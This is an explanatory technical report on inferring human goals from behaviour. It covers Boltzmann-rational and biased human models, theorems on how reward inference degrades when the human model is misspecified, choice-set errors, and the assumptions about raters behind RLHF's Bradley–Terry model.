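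Bobu and colleagues tested their model, called LESS, in an online study. One group saw two equally short routes, one on each side of an obstacle, and 47.5% of them went left. A second group saw two extra routes on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of this group would go left, while LESS predicted that 47.5% still would. In fact, 41% did. The second group's 37 people were enough to reject the Boltzmann prediction but not to show that LESS is exactly right.

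The defect also distorts what a robot learns about goals. Suppose the robot is unsure whether the user is indifferent or values the left side of the pond by 1 more than the right, and β is 1. With one route on each side, seeing her go left makes the odds that she prefers the left 1.46 times as high. With three near-identical routes on the right, the Boltzmann model makes those odds 1.9 times as high, although she has done the same thing. If the robot is instead unsure whether she is indifferent or values the right by 1 more, seeing her take one of those three routes raises the odds that she prefers the right by a factor of only 1.19. LESS gives a factor of 1.46 in all these cases.

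LESS requires engineers to decide which features make two routes similar. It also had mixed results when Bobu and colleagues asked twelve people to guide a robot arm. The researchers checked whether the robot reached the same conclusions when it compared a person's movement with different samples of alternatives. For single demonstrations, LESS was more consistent than the Boltzmann model in two of the three tasks, but it was less consistent when the researchers pooled all twelve people's demonstrations.

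### Temptation and false beliefs

Some models include specific mistakes in how a person plans. For instance, a short-sighted person can be modeled as looking only a few steps ahead. This adds one parameter and explains why people settle for a small reward nearby, but not why they make long-term plans and then abandon them.

Hyperbolic discounting can model a person who changes her mind as a reward gets closer. It multiplies a reward by 1/(1 + kd), where d is the delay and k measures impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31, or about $3.23 now, and $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32, or about $3.44, so she plans to wait for the $110. On the thirtieth day, the $100 is available immediately and the $110 is worth only 110/2, or $55, so she takes the $100. A person with a fixed discount factor would not change her mind this way, because each extra day of delay reduces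 a reward's value by the same proportion.

Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hyperbolic discounter. A naive one doesn't foresee that she will change her mind, so she takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A sophisticated one knows she would give in, so she takes a longer path that avoids the shop.

The program by Evans and colleagues uses Bayes' rule to compare many possible people, who differ in their preferences, beliefs, impatience and randomness. In one test, an imaginary person ended up at the doughnut shop on two of three trips and took the longer path to the café on the other. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. Under a model without temptation, the same trips suggest that she prefers doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the trips, 54% thought that she preferred the café, which is well within the margin of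 error of an even split. Because the person was imaginary, there was no true answer to check, and the researchers want future work to find a better standard than human opinion.

She may also have taken the longer path because she was walking to a noodle shop and didn't know it had closed. To allow for this, the program keeps her beliefs separate from the facts. If a user sends a delivery robot to a collection point that has closed, the robot could likewise consider that she may not know this, instead of concluding that she wants it to make a pointless trip. But beliefs and preferences can often explain the same action, so a single trip may not show which was responsible.

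Chan and colleagues organise biases like these by the part of the planning calculation they change.

| Part of the calculation | Change | Resulting person |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best action | Better actions are only more likely | Boltzmann-rational |
| Transition probabilities | Good outcomes seem likelier than they are | Optimistic |
| Reward | Losses count for more than gains | Loss-averse |
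| Adding up rewards | Only the most intense moment counts | Indifferent to how long things last |
| Discounting | Later rewards count for too little | Short-sighted |

They then simulated such people and had a program infer their goals. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's true goals, and inferring them from behaviour would already require a model of how people act. When the program treated a biased person as merely noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored her behaviour. It did better when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, though it is harder to say how much error a robot can tolerate.

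Chan and colleagues also found that a program with the right model often learned more from biased people than from rational ones. In their driving example, a rational driver does the same thing whether she prefers high or low speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if she likes speed and stays in her lane if she doesn't, so the program can infer her preference. In small random tasks, every bias they tried except loss aversion had this advantage at some strength.

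### Making good use of limited thought

A list of biases is never complete. Psychologists have reported dozens of biases and proposed so many mental shortcuts that it is hard to predict which one a person will use in a new situation. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) try to derive people's mistakes from a single principle, that people make the best use of limited time and brainpower. They adapt bounded optimality, an idea from AI. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program the machine could run would do better.

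Suppose the user is scrolling through a long list of delivery slots. Each is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10 to her, and considering another slot takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.8. If the best slot so far is worth x, the next one will improve on it by (10 − x)²/20 on average. This is more than 0.8 only if x is below 6, so her best strategy is to take the first slot worth at least 6. The economist Herbert Simon called this kind of strategy satisficing. If she takes a slot worth 7 when there is a 9 further down, a robot that assumes perfect optimality will wrongly infer that she prefers the 7 to the 9.

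Resource rationality can explain very different habits in the same way. One application is Ho and colleagues' theory that people ignore obstacles in a maze when considering them isn't worth the effort. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, habits can also be a way to avoid effortful planning under time pressure. They favor this approach because it allows for mistakes but gives more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer.

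The drawback is that the modeller has to work out what a person's mind can do and how much effort each step of thinking takes. Lieder and Griffiths note that these limits can change, for example when people are exhausted. A modeller who is free to choose the penalties for thinking can also make almost anything look sensible. If the penalty for considering another slot is 5, taking the first one is optimal, however bad it is. The penalties therefore need independent support, such as measurements of how long people take to decide.

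### Learning the human model along with the goals

Instead of choosing a model of how people act, engineers could try to have the robot learn one from the same behaviour it uses to infer people's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough to learn both.

One model divides a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. For any reward function and any policy π, some planner turns that reward function into π, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π.

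Suppose the robot knows exactly what its user would do in every situation. It still has many ways to explain her.

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Safe, cheap deliveries | Sensibly, with some human mistakes |
| The exact opposite | Against her own goals, with the same mistakes |
| Nothing | By reflex |
| To do whatever she is doing at each moment | Perfectly |
| To avoid whatever she is doing at each moment | As badly as possible |

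All five explanations predict the same behaviour everywhere, so the robot can't learn which is right by observing more. In the earlier examples, Bayesian learning went wrong because the true hypothesis was missing. Here it may well be on the list, but the robot has no evidence for choosing it. If the robot accepts the second explanation, it will try to give the user what she hates. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that, whatever the robot does, the result is at least half as bad as the worst it could have achieved, as judged by some reward function that fits her behaviour.

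Scientists who have several explanations for the same evidence usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function, much as AIXI does for possible worlds. They argue that this doesn't help:

1. To turn the sensible explanation into its opposite, a programmer only has to put a minus sign in front of the goal and reverse the planner. This takes very little extra code, so the two are about equally simple.
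2. Anyone who has an explanation can run the planner on the goal to get the user's behaviour. An explanation therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest description of what she does.
3. The last three explanations in the table are little more than that description, so they are among the simplest possible.
4. The sensible explanation must also specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are, which probably makes it longer. If it is 20 bits longer, a preference for short programs favours the others by about a million to one.

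The fourth step is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people from different cultures judge rationality differently, and that even one person's judgements can change with the order of the questions. But the first step is a problem even if the conjecture is false, because it leaves the robot unable to choose between the user's goals and their opposite.

The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single digit, but they would need to know the explanation first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem either.

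### Adding assumptions

People infer each other's goals all the time, and they often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone.

In one example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet with a very strong hand. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and his confidence may have convinced her that she will lose. She makes the same move in both cases, although her goals are opposite. Looking inside her head might reveal which goal she has by showing whether she was calculating odds or studying Bob, but an observer would still have to know what her thoughts referred to.

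Resource rationality is another possible source of assumptions, since a person who carefully works against her own goals is not making good use of her brain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it may avoid the problem, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that explaining biases as adaptations to the environment in which people evolved would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that this approach treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

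Shah and colleagues tested some simpler assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough, because somebody who always works against her goals also plans consistently. They therefore added one of two further assumptions, each with its own method:

- **The robot knows the person's goals in some tasks.** A neural network learns how she plans from 7,000 examples with known goals, then infers her goals in 1,000 others.
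- **The person is close to optimal.** The network first learns to imitate an optimal planner. The program then adjusts the network and its guesses about her goals together until they fit what she does.

They tried both methods on twelve kinds of simulated people: an optimal planner, two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, an overconfident one, an underconfident one, and a noisy version of each. Each score is the share of the possible reward that somebody would earn by pursuing the inferred goals.

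| Method | Average of all twelve | Optimal person | Boltzmann-rational person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Learned planner, some goals known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Learned planner, no goals known | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| The same, without first imitating an optimal planner | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
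| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

On average, both methods of learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions. Shah and colleagues are still cautious, because the exact planner scored about ten points higher than any of the networks when the person was optimal. A network only approximates planning, and its errors can outweigh what the robot gains from learning a person's biases. The exact planner also scored at least 96% with most of the biased people who acted without noise, perhaps because these people still reached the best square in the end. But it failed badly with Boltzmann-rational people, so its advantage depends on people making few random mistakes.

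The program that never imitated an optimal planner scored 2.6% but predicted 72% of the optimal person's moves, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem can arise in ordinary training as well as in theory. All these results come from simulated people on small grids. Real people probably have different biases in different tasks, so what a robot learns from how its user orders groceries may not apply to how she crosses a road.

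### Whether preferences are the right unit

All the methods so far represent what a person wants by assigning a number to each outcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, no matter how well the robot models the person's planning.

One reason is that numbers can always be compared, but people's values sometimes can't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying poor in a democracy and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither without thinking them equally good. If she did think them equally good, a slightly higher salary in one country would make her prefer it. They cite experiments that found gaps of this kind in people's preferences.

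A reward function that scores each moment separately also can't easily represent promises, because whether an action keeps a promise depends on what the person said earlier. Scoring whole histories avoids this problem but makes goals much harder to infer. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, she may like apples more, or she may value only that exact sequence of purchases.

Their deeper objection is that people form preferences from reasons, so a robot that knows only the preference can't tell how it will carry over to a new situation. Suppose the user prefers the quiet street, and then roadworks fill it with dust. She will still prefer it if she worries about the robot hitting someone, but she may not if she chose it to keep her food away from exhaust fumes.

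Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling decisions in three stages. A person first judges each option separately by each of her values, such as safety and speed. She then weighs these judgements against each other as far as she can, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she acts. If a robot using this model finds that its user has no settled view on how to trade safety against speed, it can ask her instead of assuming an answer.

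Defenders of reward functions argue that any task an intelligent agent can accomplish can be described as maximising reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that this works only if the state includes all the relevant history. Engineers can often add that history, for example by including "promised to arrive by six" in the robot's state, but only for the promises they think of. Defenders can also treat safety and speed as separate features of one reward function, but this still assumes that the user can always trade one for the other.

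A stronger argument for reward functions is that they are compact. A list of comparisons between possible futures would be enormous and would give the robot little guidance in a new situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this and want any replacement to be compact too. They also do not object to learning rewards for narrow tasks, or in situations where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. A reward function is probably adequate for a task as narrow as delivering parcels, but not for advising the user on whether to emigrate.

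The proposal also makes inference harder because it puts more hidden steps between what a person values and what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann show how little behaviour reveals about even one hidden step. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that decisions alone may not be enough to infer values. They suggest also using language models, which learn from human writing how people use words such as "helpful", but they think language models alone would be poor models of people.

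## Estimating how much error in a human model goal inference can bear

Suppose the delivery robot's user can have a sandwich now, worth 1 to her, or wait three steps for a hot meal worth 4. Her discount factor is 0.5 per step, so the meal is worth only 4 × 0.5³, or 0.5, to her now, and she takes the sandwich. The robot assumes her discount factor is 0.9. Someone with that discount factor would have waited for any meal worth more than 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, so the robot concludes that the meal is worth less than about 1.37 to her. If it later has to choose between bringing her the meal at once and a salad worth 2, it will bring the salad.

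A perfectly rational user's choice gives the robot only an upper limit. If she is Boltzmann-rational, meaning she picks the better option more often but not always, the robot can work out a specific value. With β = 1, she waits for the meal 38% of the time, so the robot looks for the value at which its own model also predicts 38%. The last column of the table shows what the model would then predict if the meal took one step to arrive instead of three.

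| Discount factor the robot assumes | Value it infers for the meal | Predicted chance that she waits one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 4.00 | 73% |
| 0.51 | 3.77 | 72% |
| 0.6 | 2.31 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 41% |

When a robot infers a person's goals, a small error in the discount factor it assumes for her does little harm and a large one does a lot, but small errors matter more when the goal is further away. If her true discount factor is 0.98 and the robot assumes 0.99, it will infer that a goal 100 steps away has 36% of its true value to her.

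All four models fit her original choices perfectly, so the engineers would notice nothing wrong until the delivery time changed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls this behavioural misspecification. It occurs when the person does not decide in the way the model assumes, and the reward function the robot infers may not be hers. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the main form of reward inference.) In statistical misspecification, by contrast, the software cannot represent her behaviour accurately. A more flexible network may fix that, but it won't correct a wrong discount factor.

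No human model will be exactly right, so engineers need to know whether the inferred goals improve as the model does. Researchers have studied this mathematically and reached conclusions that seem to contradict each other.

### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study a robot that picks the goal under which a person's actions are most probable. They describe the goal by one or more numbers, θ, and measure the robot's error by the squared distance between the inferred and true θ. They measure the human model's error by the divergence D from Berk's theorem about false hypotheses, where D is zero for a perfect model.

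They first show that if actions are continuous, as steering angles are, then for any human model, any set of recorded actions and any limit on D, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that limit in every situation and for every goal, but about whom the robot's squared error is more than half the largest possible. Unlucky data can't explain this error, since each recorded action is the one she was most likely to take.

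For example, suppose the robot sees a person steer within a very narrow band of angles. She is 1,000 times as likely to do this as the robot's model predicts, but only if she has goal A. If the model gives the band a probability of one in a million under goal A, a person with that goal steers within it about one time in a thousand, and D is only about 0.006. But seeing her steer there should raise the odds of goal A by an extra factor of 1,000. The robot's model omits that factor, so the robot may infer goal B.

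Hong and colleagues think that such people are unlikely to exist. The person's quirk has to fall on exactly the angles the robot happened to record, and she must hardly ever choose the angles right next to them. Under a condition that rules this out, they prove that

average of (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/c) × D

The average is over the sets of actions the robot might have recorded, and D is averaged over the situations the person actually gets into. The condition, called strong log-concavity, is that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, must bend downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. The curve then has a single peak, which is sharper when c is larger.

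With plenty of data, the bound follows in three steps.

1. The robot picks the θ that gives the data the highest average log-probability under its model. Because the curve bends, the true θ scores lower by at least c/2 times the squared error.
2. No model can give the data a higher average log-probability than the person's true probabilities do.
3. The gap in step 1 is therefore no larger than the gap between the person's true probabilities and the robot's model at the true θ, which is D.

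In the meal example, suppose the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.51 and knows that the meal is worth between 1 and 5. D is then about 0.00011 and c about 0.0037, so the estimate can be off by at most 0.25, and it is actually off by 0.23. Since the bound applies to the squared error, engineers have to cut D to a quarter of its value to halve the possible error.

Roughly, log-concavity means that if an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it can't become attractive again as θ rises further. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But Hong and colleagues found a simple task that breaks the condition. On a grid of nine squares, moving up is the best action when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. Their model gives "up" the same weight at θ = 2 and θ = 8, so a tiny error in the model could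 move the robot's estimate from one value to the other.

They also bound D itself for particular biases. If a person's discount factor is γ and the robot assumes γ′, then

D ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

This bound shows that D goes to zero as the model's discount factor approaches the correct value, but it can be very loose. With three actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, the bound is 300, whereas a model that assumes the person picks among the three actions at random never has a D above 1.1. Hong and colleagues prove a similar bound for people with false beliefs about what their actions will do.

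### Grids, a lunar lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues simulated people on three small grids to see whether the error stays in proportion in practice. Each person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and had to avoid lava. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some people underestimated this chance and tried for the goal when they should have settled for the waypoint. Others discounted the future too heavily and stopped at the waypoint. The robot assumed that everyone was noisily optimal and had to infer the value of the goal. On all three grids, the robot's error was small whenever D was small.

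The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The robot had to infer the pad's horizontal position from how the pilot flew. Some simulated pilots misjudged the engines' power, and others were still learning to fly.

Ten real people also played the game, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate these players and treated it as the true human. The robot's human model was a mixture of this network and a nearly optimal pilot. The robot located the pad more accurately as the network's share of the mixture increased.

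This is encouraging, but real modelling is harder. Mixing more of the right answer into a model moves it straight towards the truth, whereas adding one psychological bias may fix one error and expose another. The unknown reward was also a single number in every experiment. Representing a user's wishes about price, speed, safety and noise would take several numbers, and errors in some could offset errors in others.

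### Judging a goal by how it ranks policies

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) treat a human model as a function that turns a reward function into a policy. The robot assumes the person follows one such function, f, but she actually follows another, g. If R is her true reward function, then with unlimited data the robot learns her policy g(R) exactly and looks for a reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). Skalse and Abate study how different R′ can be from R.

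Skalse and Abate compare two reward functions by how each ranks all possible policies, because comparing their numbers directly can be misleading. Suppose one user values the quiet street at 1 and the busy one at 0, and another values them at 100 and 0. The numbers are far apart, but a robot should do the same for both users. Now suppose one user values the quiet street at 0.01, another values it at −0.01, and both value the busy one at 0. The numbers are close, but the users want opposite things.

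They prove that two reward functions give the same ranking only if they differ by some combination of three changes:

- **Scaling:** multiplying every reward by the same positive number.
- **Redistribution:** moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average.
- **Potential shaping:** adding γx to the reward for entering a state and subtracting x from the reward for leaving it, where γ is the discount factor. The subtraction comes one step later, so the two cancel.

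The two most common human models differ a lot in how much error they tolerate.

| Robot's model | It finds the best policy if | It ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | The model is exactly right | It has no guarantee, even if the model is exactly right |
| Boltzmann rationality | The person sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | The person is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |

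The middle column's entry for Boltzmann rationality allows a surprisingly wide range of behavior. A person only has to choose the best action more often than any other in every situation, and her mistakes don't have to follow the Boltzmann formula. The tired user who wants fruit but orders doughnuts eight times out of ten doesn't meet this requirement. Neither does the user who takes the sandwich, if the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.9, because Skalse and Abate define the best action by the discount factor in the robot's model.

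A wrong β doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies every inferred value by the same number. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for its own method, as long as the rescaled rewards are not too large for the algorithm to consider. But the scale matters if the robot has to weigh one user's wishes against another's. β must also be the same in every situation. If the user chooses streets carefully and delivery slots carelessly, the robot can still find her best policy, but it may misjudge how she would trade a better street against a better delivery slot.

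### Small errors that can be ruinous

Skalse and Abate also proved in 2023 that a robot that assumes the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities isn't guaranteed to find the person's best policy. Their next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that even nearly correct values don't guarantee a policy similar to the best one, contrary to what they had supposed.

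The later paper measures the difference between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. It removes redistribution and potential shaping, scales the remainder to a standard length, and then takes half the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Nearly all pairs are close to 0.5, meaning they are more or less unrelated. A small distance guarantees that a robot pursuing one goal instead of the other loses only a small part of the difference between the best and worst possible policies.

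Skalse and Abate call a model f ε-robust to misspecification with g if it meets four conditions.

1. Whenever f(R′) = g(R), the distance between R′ and R is at most ε.
2. Whenever f(R′) = f(R), the distance is also at most ε, so the model would have worked if it had been true.
3. The person never behaves in a way that the model cannot explain.
4. The two models really are different.

Their first theorem about small errors covers every continuous model, including Boltzmann rationality. A model is continuous if a slight change in rewards changes behaviour only slightly. No continuous model can guarantee a distance below 1 if the person's behaviour differs even slightly from what the model predicts.

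For example, suppose the quiet street is worth 10.01 to the user and the busy one 10. With β = 1, she chooses the quiet street 50.25% of the time. If the values were swapped, she would choose it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point is therefore enough to reverse the preference the robot infers.

A nearly indifferent user loses only 0.01 if the robot picks the wrong street, though the distance measure doesn't show this because it scales all goals to the same length. A careless user with a β of 0.001 would lose 10, yet she chooses the better street just as often as the first user, 50.25% of the time. The robot can't tell the two users apart, so it should be wary of inferring anything from behaviour that is close to random.

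The theorem about discount factors is more alarming. Skalse and Abate explain it with an agent that can go straight to its destination or stop on the way. Suppose two users are walking home and can stop at a café. Both have a discount factor of 0.90, but the robot assumes 0.91.

- The first user gets an extra 900 for entering the café and loses an extra 1,000 when she leaves. To her, the total is 900 − 0.90 × 1,000, which is zero.
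- The second user loses 900 on entering and gets 1,000 on leaving, which also adds up to zero.

The two users behave identically, so the robot infers the same reward function for both. But with a discount factor of 0.91, the extra rewards add up to −10 for the first user and +10 for the second. If the robot plans with that discount factor, it should keep the first user away from the café and take the second one there, so any single reward function it infers will be badly wrong for at least one of them.

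Reducing the error in the discount factor doesn't solve the problem. If the robot assumed 0.901, payoffs ten times as large would have the same effect. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, rules out a guaranteed distance below 0.5. This holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next.

Wrong transition probabilities can do the same damage. Suppose two users walk on a slippery grid, where a step right is equally likely to move them straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The first user gets 1 for each of these moves. The second loses 1 for moving straight right and gets 2 for either diagonal, so a step right is worth 1 on average to both. If the rewards for moving left are the exact opposite, the two users will always behave alike. But if the robot assumes that nobody slips, it should take the first user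 right and the second one left. The theorem applies even if the robot is wrong about only one action in one state.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites Skalse and Abate for the result that an incorrect human model almost always leads to an incorrect reward function. This is too strong as a practical conclusion, because a Boltzmann model can be wrong about a person's mistakes in many ways and still identify her best policy, and the theorems about discount factors and transition probabilities show what can happen but not how often it does. *Supervised Reward Inference* avoids assuming a human model by learning the connection between behaviour and rewards from data, but this requires examples in which somebody already knows what the people wanted.

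### Why both results can be true

The theorems don't contradict each other, because they are about different things.

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| How they measure error in the goal | Distance between the numbers that describe it | Difference in how it ranks policies |
| Which goals they allow | Goals described by a few chosen numbers, and by just one in the experiments | Any reward function, unless a theorem restricts them |
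| What a guarantee has to cover | The average over possible data, if log-concavity holds | Every possible goal, including the worst case |

Skalse and Abate object to the earlier work's distance measure and to its assumption that only one reward function fits the data best, when usually many do. They also point out that it does not establish whether strong log-concavity should hold in ordinary cases. Hong and colleagues had already listed most of these points as limitations, and had warned that anyone who relies on their bound when strong log-concavity fails could make catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

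The distance measure matters least in the grid experiments. The waypoint is always worth 1, which fixes the scale, and the only unknown is how much more the goal is worth. A small numerical error therefore can't turn a goal into its opposite, as it can when all the values are close to zero.

The choice of allowed goals explains more of the disagreement. The café example needs huge payoffs that almost cancel, and a robot that infers only the value of one destination can't represent them. Skalse and Abate give the extreme case in which only one transition in the environment carries a reward. A wrong discount factor then doesn't affect which policies are best, so their negative result about discounting no longer applies.

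Engineers can use less drastic restrictions. Suppose the user prefers the route past the café by 1, and the engineers know that any offsetting payoffs are at most 20. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor shifts the comparison by at most 0.2, which isn't enough to reverse her preference. This works only if the limit of 20 is correct. A large network that can give every transition its own reward has no such limit unless its training favours simple reward functions.

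Under Skalse and Abate's definition, a single bad pair of reward functions, however unlikely, is also enough to stop a model from being robust. They suggest that engineers could choose a set of likely reward functions that contains the true one with a probability of, for example, 95%, and make the robot infer only members of that set. If the model is ε-robust within the set, the robot's error is at most ε with a probability of at least 95%. Nobody has yet shown that people's actual goals form a set like this.

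*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds that the inferred reward carries over to new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour does. This result assumes that her behaviour matches what someone with a nearby reward function would do. The café example shows that this assumption can fail even when the model's discount factor is only slightly wrong.

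### The right bias with the wrong strength

In their random tasks, Chan and colleagues gave each simulated person one of 64 possible goals. They scored the robot by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true goal, so a lower score is better. A robot that learns nothing gives each goal a probability of 1/64 and scores about 4.2. A robot that becomes confident in a wrong goal, and gives the true one a probability of 1/1,000, scores 6.9. A robot that treats a biased person as merely noisy can make this mistake and score worse than one that never watched her.

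In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the larger one. A robot that knows she is short-sighted but misjudges how far ahead she looks will often make a much better inference.

Chan and colleagues found that the robot inferred people's goals better with a model of the wrong kind of short-sightedness than with the Boltzmann model. They simulated some people who planned only a fixed number of steps ahead and others who planned further but discounted the future too heavily, then gave the robot the model of one group and showed it the behavior of the other.

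These results fit Skalse and Abate's theorem about discount factors, because the tasks offered few ways for payoffs to cancel. Only three of the ten states had rewards, and each reward had four possible values. For tasks like these, a rough model of a user's known bias is a better starting point than assuming that all her mistakes are random. But in these tests, the robot was told in advance roughly which bias to expect.

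### Options the person never had

A robot can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she doesn't notice the cheaper, larger packet next to it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

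Freedman and colleagues simulated people who picked the best route they knew of across a grid with lava. The robot assumed that people were choosing from a different set of routes. The table shows how much less reward, on average, this robot earned than one that knew each person's real options.

| Difference between the sets of options | Who has the best option | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The robot leaves out some of the person's options | Both | 0.04 |
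| The robot adds options she didn't have | Both | −0.04 |
| Each has options that the other lacks | Both | −0.001 |
| The robot adds options she didn't have | Only the robot | 0.228 |
| Each has options that the other lacks | Only the robot | 2.059 |

A negative loss means the mistake helped by making the robot more confident in the true goal. The losses in the first two rows cancel exactly. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the person would choose the same route from either set, swapping her set with the robot's turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one. The average loss is therefore zero when both orders are equally likely.

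The median loss was zero in every row, because the robot's wrong beliefs often led to the same route as the right ones. The high average in the last row comes from a few large losses, the largest being 24.7. These happen when the person picks the best of her actual options, but it is the worst of the options the robot thinks she had, so the robot infers the opposite of what she wants.

Suppose the user wants her parcel as early as possible, but the app offers her only 8 p.m. and 9 p.m., so she picks 8. The robot thinks she could have had 2, 5 or 8. With β set to 1, it compares two hypotheses, that each hour of delay lowers her utility by 0.5 or that each hour raises it by 0.5. If the robot knew her real options, her choice would lead it to favour the first hypothesis by 1.65 to 1, but with the wrong options it favours the second by 20 to 1.

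Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. In this example, that helps but doesn't solve the problem. If the robot assumes the user could have had 2, 5, 8 or 9, it still favours the wrong hypothesis by 9 to 1. The shopper's case is similar, because the robot's mistake there was to include a packet she hadn't noticed.

People can also overlook options because of how they understand the task. In another of Freedman and colleagues' simulations, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot also considered a route that ended elsewhere and avoided the lava. It inferred from her choice that she didn't much mind lava, and lost 0.67 as a result.

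### What to check first

Designers should start with the options, because a mistake about them can reverse the inferred goal and is often easy to find. The delivery company can look up which slots the app displayed when the user chose. It is harder to find out which ones she noticed, but the company can at least record how far down the list she scrolled.

Engineers can next check the user's discount factor and her beliefs about what her actions will do, by repeating the inference with several plausible values and seeing whether the robot's decision changes. In the sandwich example, the robot correctly prefers the meal to the salad if it assumes any discount factor below about 0.63. If the engineers think the true figure is between 0.4 and 0.6, they don't need a more precise estimate, but they do need one if it could be as high as 0.9.

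The engineers can measure her discount factor by offering her the same meal with different delays. Suppose β is 1. If she waits three steps 38% of the time, the delayed meal is worth 0.5 to her, and if she waits one step 73% of the time, it is worth 2. Shortening the delay by two steps makes the meal four times as valuable, so her discount factor is 0.5. If the engineers don't know β, they will need to try a third delay.

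## Checking the assumptions about people in preference training

Companies that train language models also infer what people want from their choices. A company starts with a network that has learned to predict text and usually trains it on examples of good answers. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The company uses these choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a number, and then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The standard assumption about how raters choose is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

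P(A over B) = e^(u(A)) / (e^(u(A)) + e^(u(B)))

where u is the value of an answer to the rater. This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and a β of 1. The fitted reward for A therefore exceeds that for B by the logarithm of the odds that raters pick A.

If the formula is right, enough comparisons reveal the difference in value between any two answers, and therefore which answer is best. But the formula treats all the raters as one person, who sees everything that matters and whose wishes the language model can't change. Even if these assumptions hold, the company learns only what people approve of, which may not be what is good for them.

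### Raters who want different things

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A, which is worth 1 more to each of them than answer B. The other 40% prefer B, which is worth 10 more to each of them than A. If each rater always picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the fitted reward is higher for A by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But if we count each person's less preferred answer as worth 0, the average benefit is 0.6 for A and 4 for B.

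Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. They describe a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college, where the hidden context is who the rater is. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students with low incomes. Training on their ratings teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, so the students who need it may not hear about it.

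The result for A and B depends on raters never picking the answer they like less. If each person instead follows the Bradley–Terry formula, those who slightly prefer A pick it only 73% of the time, while those who strongly prefer B almost always pick B. A then wins just 44% of the comparisons, and the fitted reward favours B by 0.25, because here too the rate of people's mistakes helps to show how strong their preferences are.

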